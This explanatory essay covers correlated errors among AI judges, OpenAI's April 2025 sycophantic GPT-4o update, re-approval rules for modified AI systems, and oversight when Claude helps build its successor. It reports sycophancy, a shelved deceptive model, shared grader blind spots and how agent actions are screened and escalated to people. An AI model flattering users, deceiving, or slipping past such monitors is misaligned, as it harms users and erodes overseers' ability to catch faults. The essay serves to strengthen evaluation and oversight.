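The hospital's two systems agree on 93% of patients. Independent systems with accuracies of 90% and 93% would agree on 84.4% (0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.07). The similarity is therefore (0.93 − 0.844) ÷ (1 − 0.844), or about 0.55, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

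Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves (average correlation 0.84). Part of this correlation arose because better models were more similar to the judges, but a weaker link remained after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across 130 models, more capable ones also made more similar mistakes.

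More recent models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three rival companies' models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The figures in the hospital example are similar. Its two systems' errors also have a correlation of 0.56 and coincide about seven times as often as chance would predict.

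A panel of *n* judges is equivalent to an estimated *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] independent judges, where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. For three judges and a correlation of 0.56, that gives 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4 independent judges. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a study in which a larger panel, of nine leading models, was worth only about two independent votes.

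When Hossain and colleagues added five small, weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel's errors became more independent, making it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%). A hospital could use a small, different model to flag doubtful answers for a person to review, without giving it a vote on the answer.

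Voting can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote could not show which one to trust.

The evidence is more encouraging for unanimous answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families all agreed on a wrong answer in none of 530 maths problems and six of 198 hard science questions. In one of the six, all four gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram.

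Different models' forecasting errors look even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

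| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Prepared tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Safety tests | Did not block the release, but focused mostly on malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off |
| Test for flattery | None in the release process |

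OpenAI's update had good test results, but a few experienced testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI initially explained that several changes had each looked beneficial but together encouraged flattery. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings, so it was less likely to catch a fault they had helped cause.

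The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback worked because the previous version still existed and the strong flattery was new. But OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, so the earlier version may have had a milder form of the same fault, which the rollback would not have removed. Fortune (2025) reported that outside experts saw no easy fix and considered flattery an industry-wide problem.

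OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes. Most importantly, it said that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a release, even if the model scored well on quantitative measures. Its decision to shelve the deceptive GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it now follows this policy.

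Letting testers' unease block a release will sometimes delay a sound model, but a short delay usually does little harm while the old model is still running. OpenAI could have kept the previous GPT-4o in service for another week while its staff worked out what the testers had noticed.

### When does a successor need fresh approval?

A regulator that approves one version of a system has to decide how much the developer may change before the system needs approval again. Requiring approval for every change delays improvements and leaves known faults in use, but without any further approval the system may gradually become a different one from the one approved.

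The FDA can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. Manufacturers generally have to make a new submission each time they significantly modify an approved device, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. A predetermined change control plan lets them make the changes it covers without one. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the three parts the FDA recommends: a description of the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Knobbe Martens points out that the guidance isn't legally enforceable.

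The plan's value depends on the test it sets. Suppose the maker of the hospital's triage software plans to retrain it every year on new records from the same hospitals. The version with 20 new errors passes if the plan requires only higher accuracy, but fails if the plan also limits new errors to 1% of the cases the old version got right, because it gets 2.2% of those cases wrong. A plan could also set separate limits for children and other groups, and require doctors to check a sample of the cases on which both versions agree.

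Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. As with the American plans, a provider can avoid repeating the assessment by describing and assessing a change in advance.

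It is still unclear how this will work in practice. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification. It also points out that a new use can move a system into a higher risk category. For example, if the hospital's booking agent started deciding which patients needed surgery first, its original classification as an office tool might no longer apply.

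A useful test is whether the evidence for the old approval still describes the new system. Retraining within agreed limits can usually go ahead under a plan. A different base model should normally need new approval, because any of the system's behaviour may have changed. Using the system for a new group of patients or removing a safeguard should also normally need new approval, even if the model stays the same. The Therac-25 accidents followed the removal of a safeguard.

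The developer's sense of how big a change is makes a poor test. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. If the triage software uses another company's model, and that company updates it without notice, the software's maker may not even know about the change. The maker should insist on a fixed version of the model and treat that version's retirement as a change that needs assessing.

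The strongest argument against requiring fresh approval is that it can delay a repair. If the current version misses sick children, a corrected version should not wait months for a regulator. The regulator could allow a narrow correction at once and review it afterwards, as long as the hospital can still suspend the software. A completely new model should not qualify just because it fixes one serious fault.

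### When the old model helps to build the new one

The predecessor increasingly helps create its successor. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude either collaborates with staff or leads in more than 90% of the work. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

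Claude helped produce the figure. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 model development tasks from its July records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how much AI contributed to the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. The ratings could be too high or too low, and the two models may share misjudgments. Anthropic could check the ratings by having people rate a random sample without seeing Claude's answers.

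Asking staff may not be more reliable. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and that the survey gave little evidence of the overall level of risk.

If Claude writes much of its successor's training data, tests and grading software, the successor can learn a mistake that the tests don't check for and the grader marks as correct. Subliminal learning could also pass on traits that no reviewer can see in the data. A second copy of Claude reviewing the work would find careless slips but probably miss many of the errors it shares with the first.

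People already see very little of what the agents do. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August. Software screens every action in advance and blocks about one in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. These checks look for dangerous actions by today's agents, so they can't replace testing the next model. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at the company, which will make it tempting to leave more of it to Claude.

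Claude should take part in the review, because it can read far more code than people can and finds some mistakes that they would miss. But it should not write all the tests or make the final decision. People, ideally from outside the company, should prepare some of the test cases and keep them where Claude cannot access them until the successor is finished. A model from another developer can help, although the results on shared errors suggest that it would be only a partly independent check.

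Using different models in training may also make the successor more capable. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models improved most when the two models in a pair made different mistakes (the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85). A developer that uses only its previous model as a teacher may therefore get a successor that is weaker and has the same faults.

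The embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised could take part in the review. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they would come from several organisations and have access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of Anthropic's staff. They would be well placed to keep the hidden test cases and to check a random sample of answers on which the old and new models agree. A named executive should still sign off the handover, and should have to explain in writing any decision to release the successor against the evaluators' advice. Anthropic should keep the predecessor running until the executive signs off, because the evaluators will need it for comparison.
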